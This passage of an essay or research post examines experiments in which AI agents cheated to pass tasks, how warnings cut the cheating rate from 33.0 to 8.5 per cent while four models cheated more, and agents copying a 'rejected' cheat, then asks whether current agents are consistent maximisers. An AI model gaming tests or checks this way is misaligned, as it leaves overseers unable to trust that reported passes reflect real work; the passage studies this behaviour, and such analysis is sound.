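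Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent with the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

### What an explicit maximiser would do differently

An agent that maximised passes would also cheat less after such a warning, because the warning lowers what it can expect to gain from cheating. So we can't tell from the overall fall in cheating whether the models were obeying an instruction or protecting their score. Neither explanation fits the four models that cheated more very well.

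Vaid also found that most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". An agent trying to get its work accepted would have little reason to copy a method that had just failed, so the agents seem to have been at least partly imitating what they saw. Together with the long sleeps and the goods sold at a loss, this suggests that many current agents aren't consistently maximising dollars, scores or approval.

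If so, their failures are not evidence against the conditional claim, which is about agents that do maximise something. Claudius's losses don't show that a machine with a well-grounded goal of making money would give in to persistent customers. The successes don't support the claim either. GPT-6 Astra made its $15,515 by following an instruction in a world where the balance always matched the dollars.

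A cheating rate of 0.8 per cent may be tolerable in an agent that cheats now and then for no consistent reason. A strict maximiser, however, would cheat whenever its utility function ranked a cheat above every other option. If its concept of success had the same flaws as the checks in these tests, its cheating rate would depend on how often it could find a cheat that scored better than honest work. The earlier results on exploited errors suggest that it would find such cheats more often as it searched through more plans.

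The experiments bear most directly on the grounding claim. Shane Legg expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to form good concepts by itself, and thought its builders could then make those concepts its goals. The first step looks much more plausible now, because language models can discuss profit, fraud and bankruptcy in detail. Nobody attempted the second step in these experiments; the developers told the models in ordinary English what to pursue, and the models pursued it in some cases but not others.
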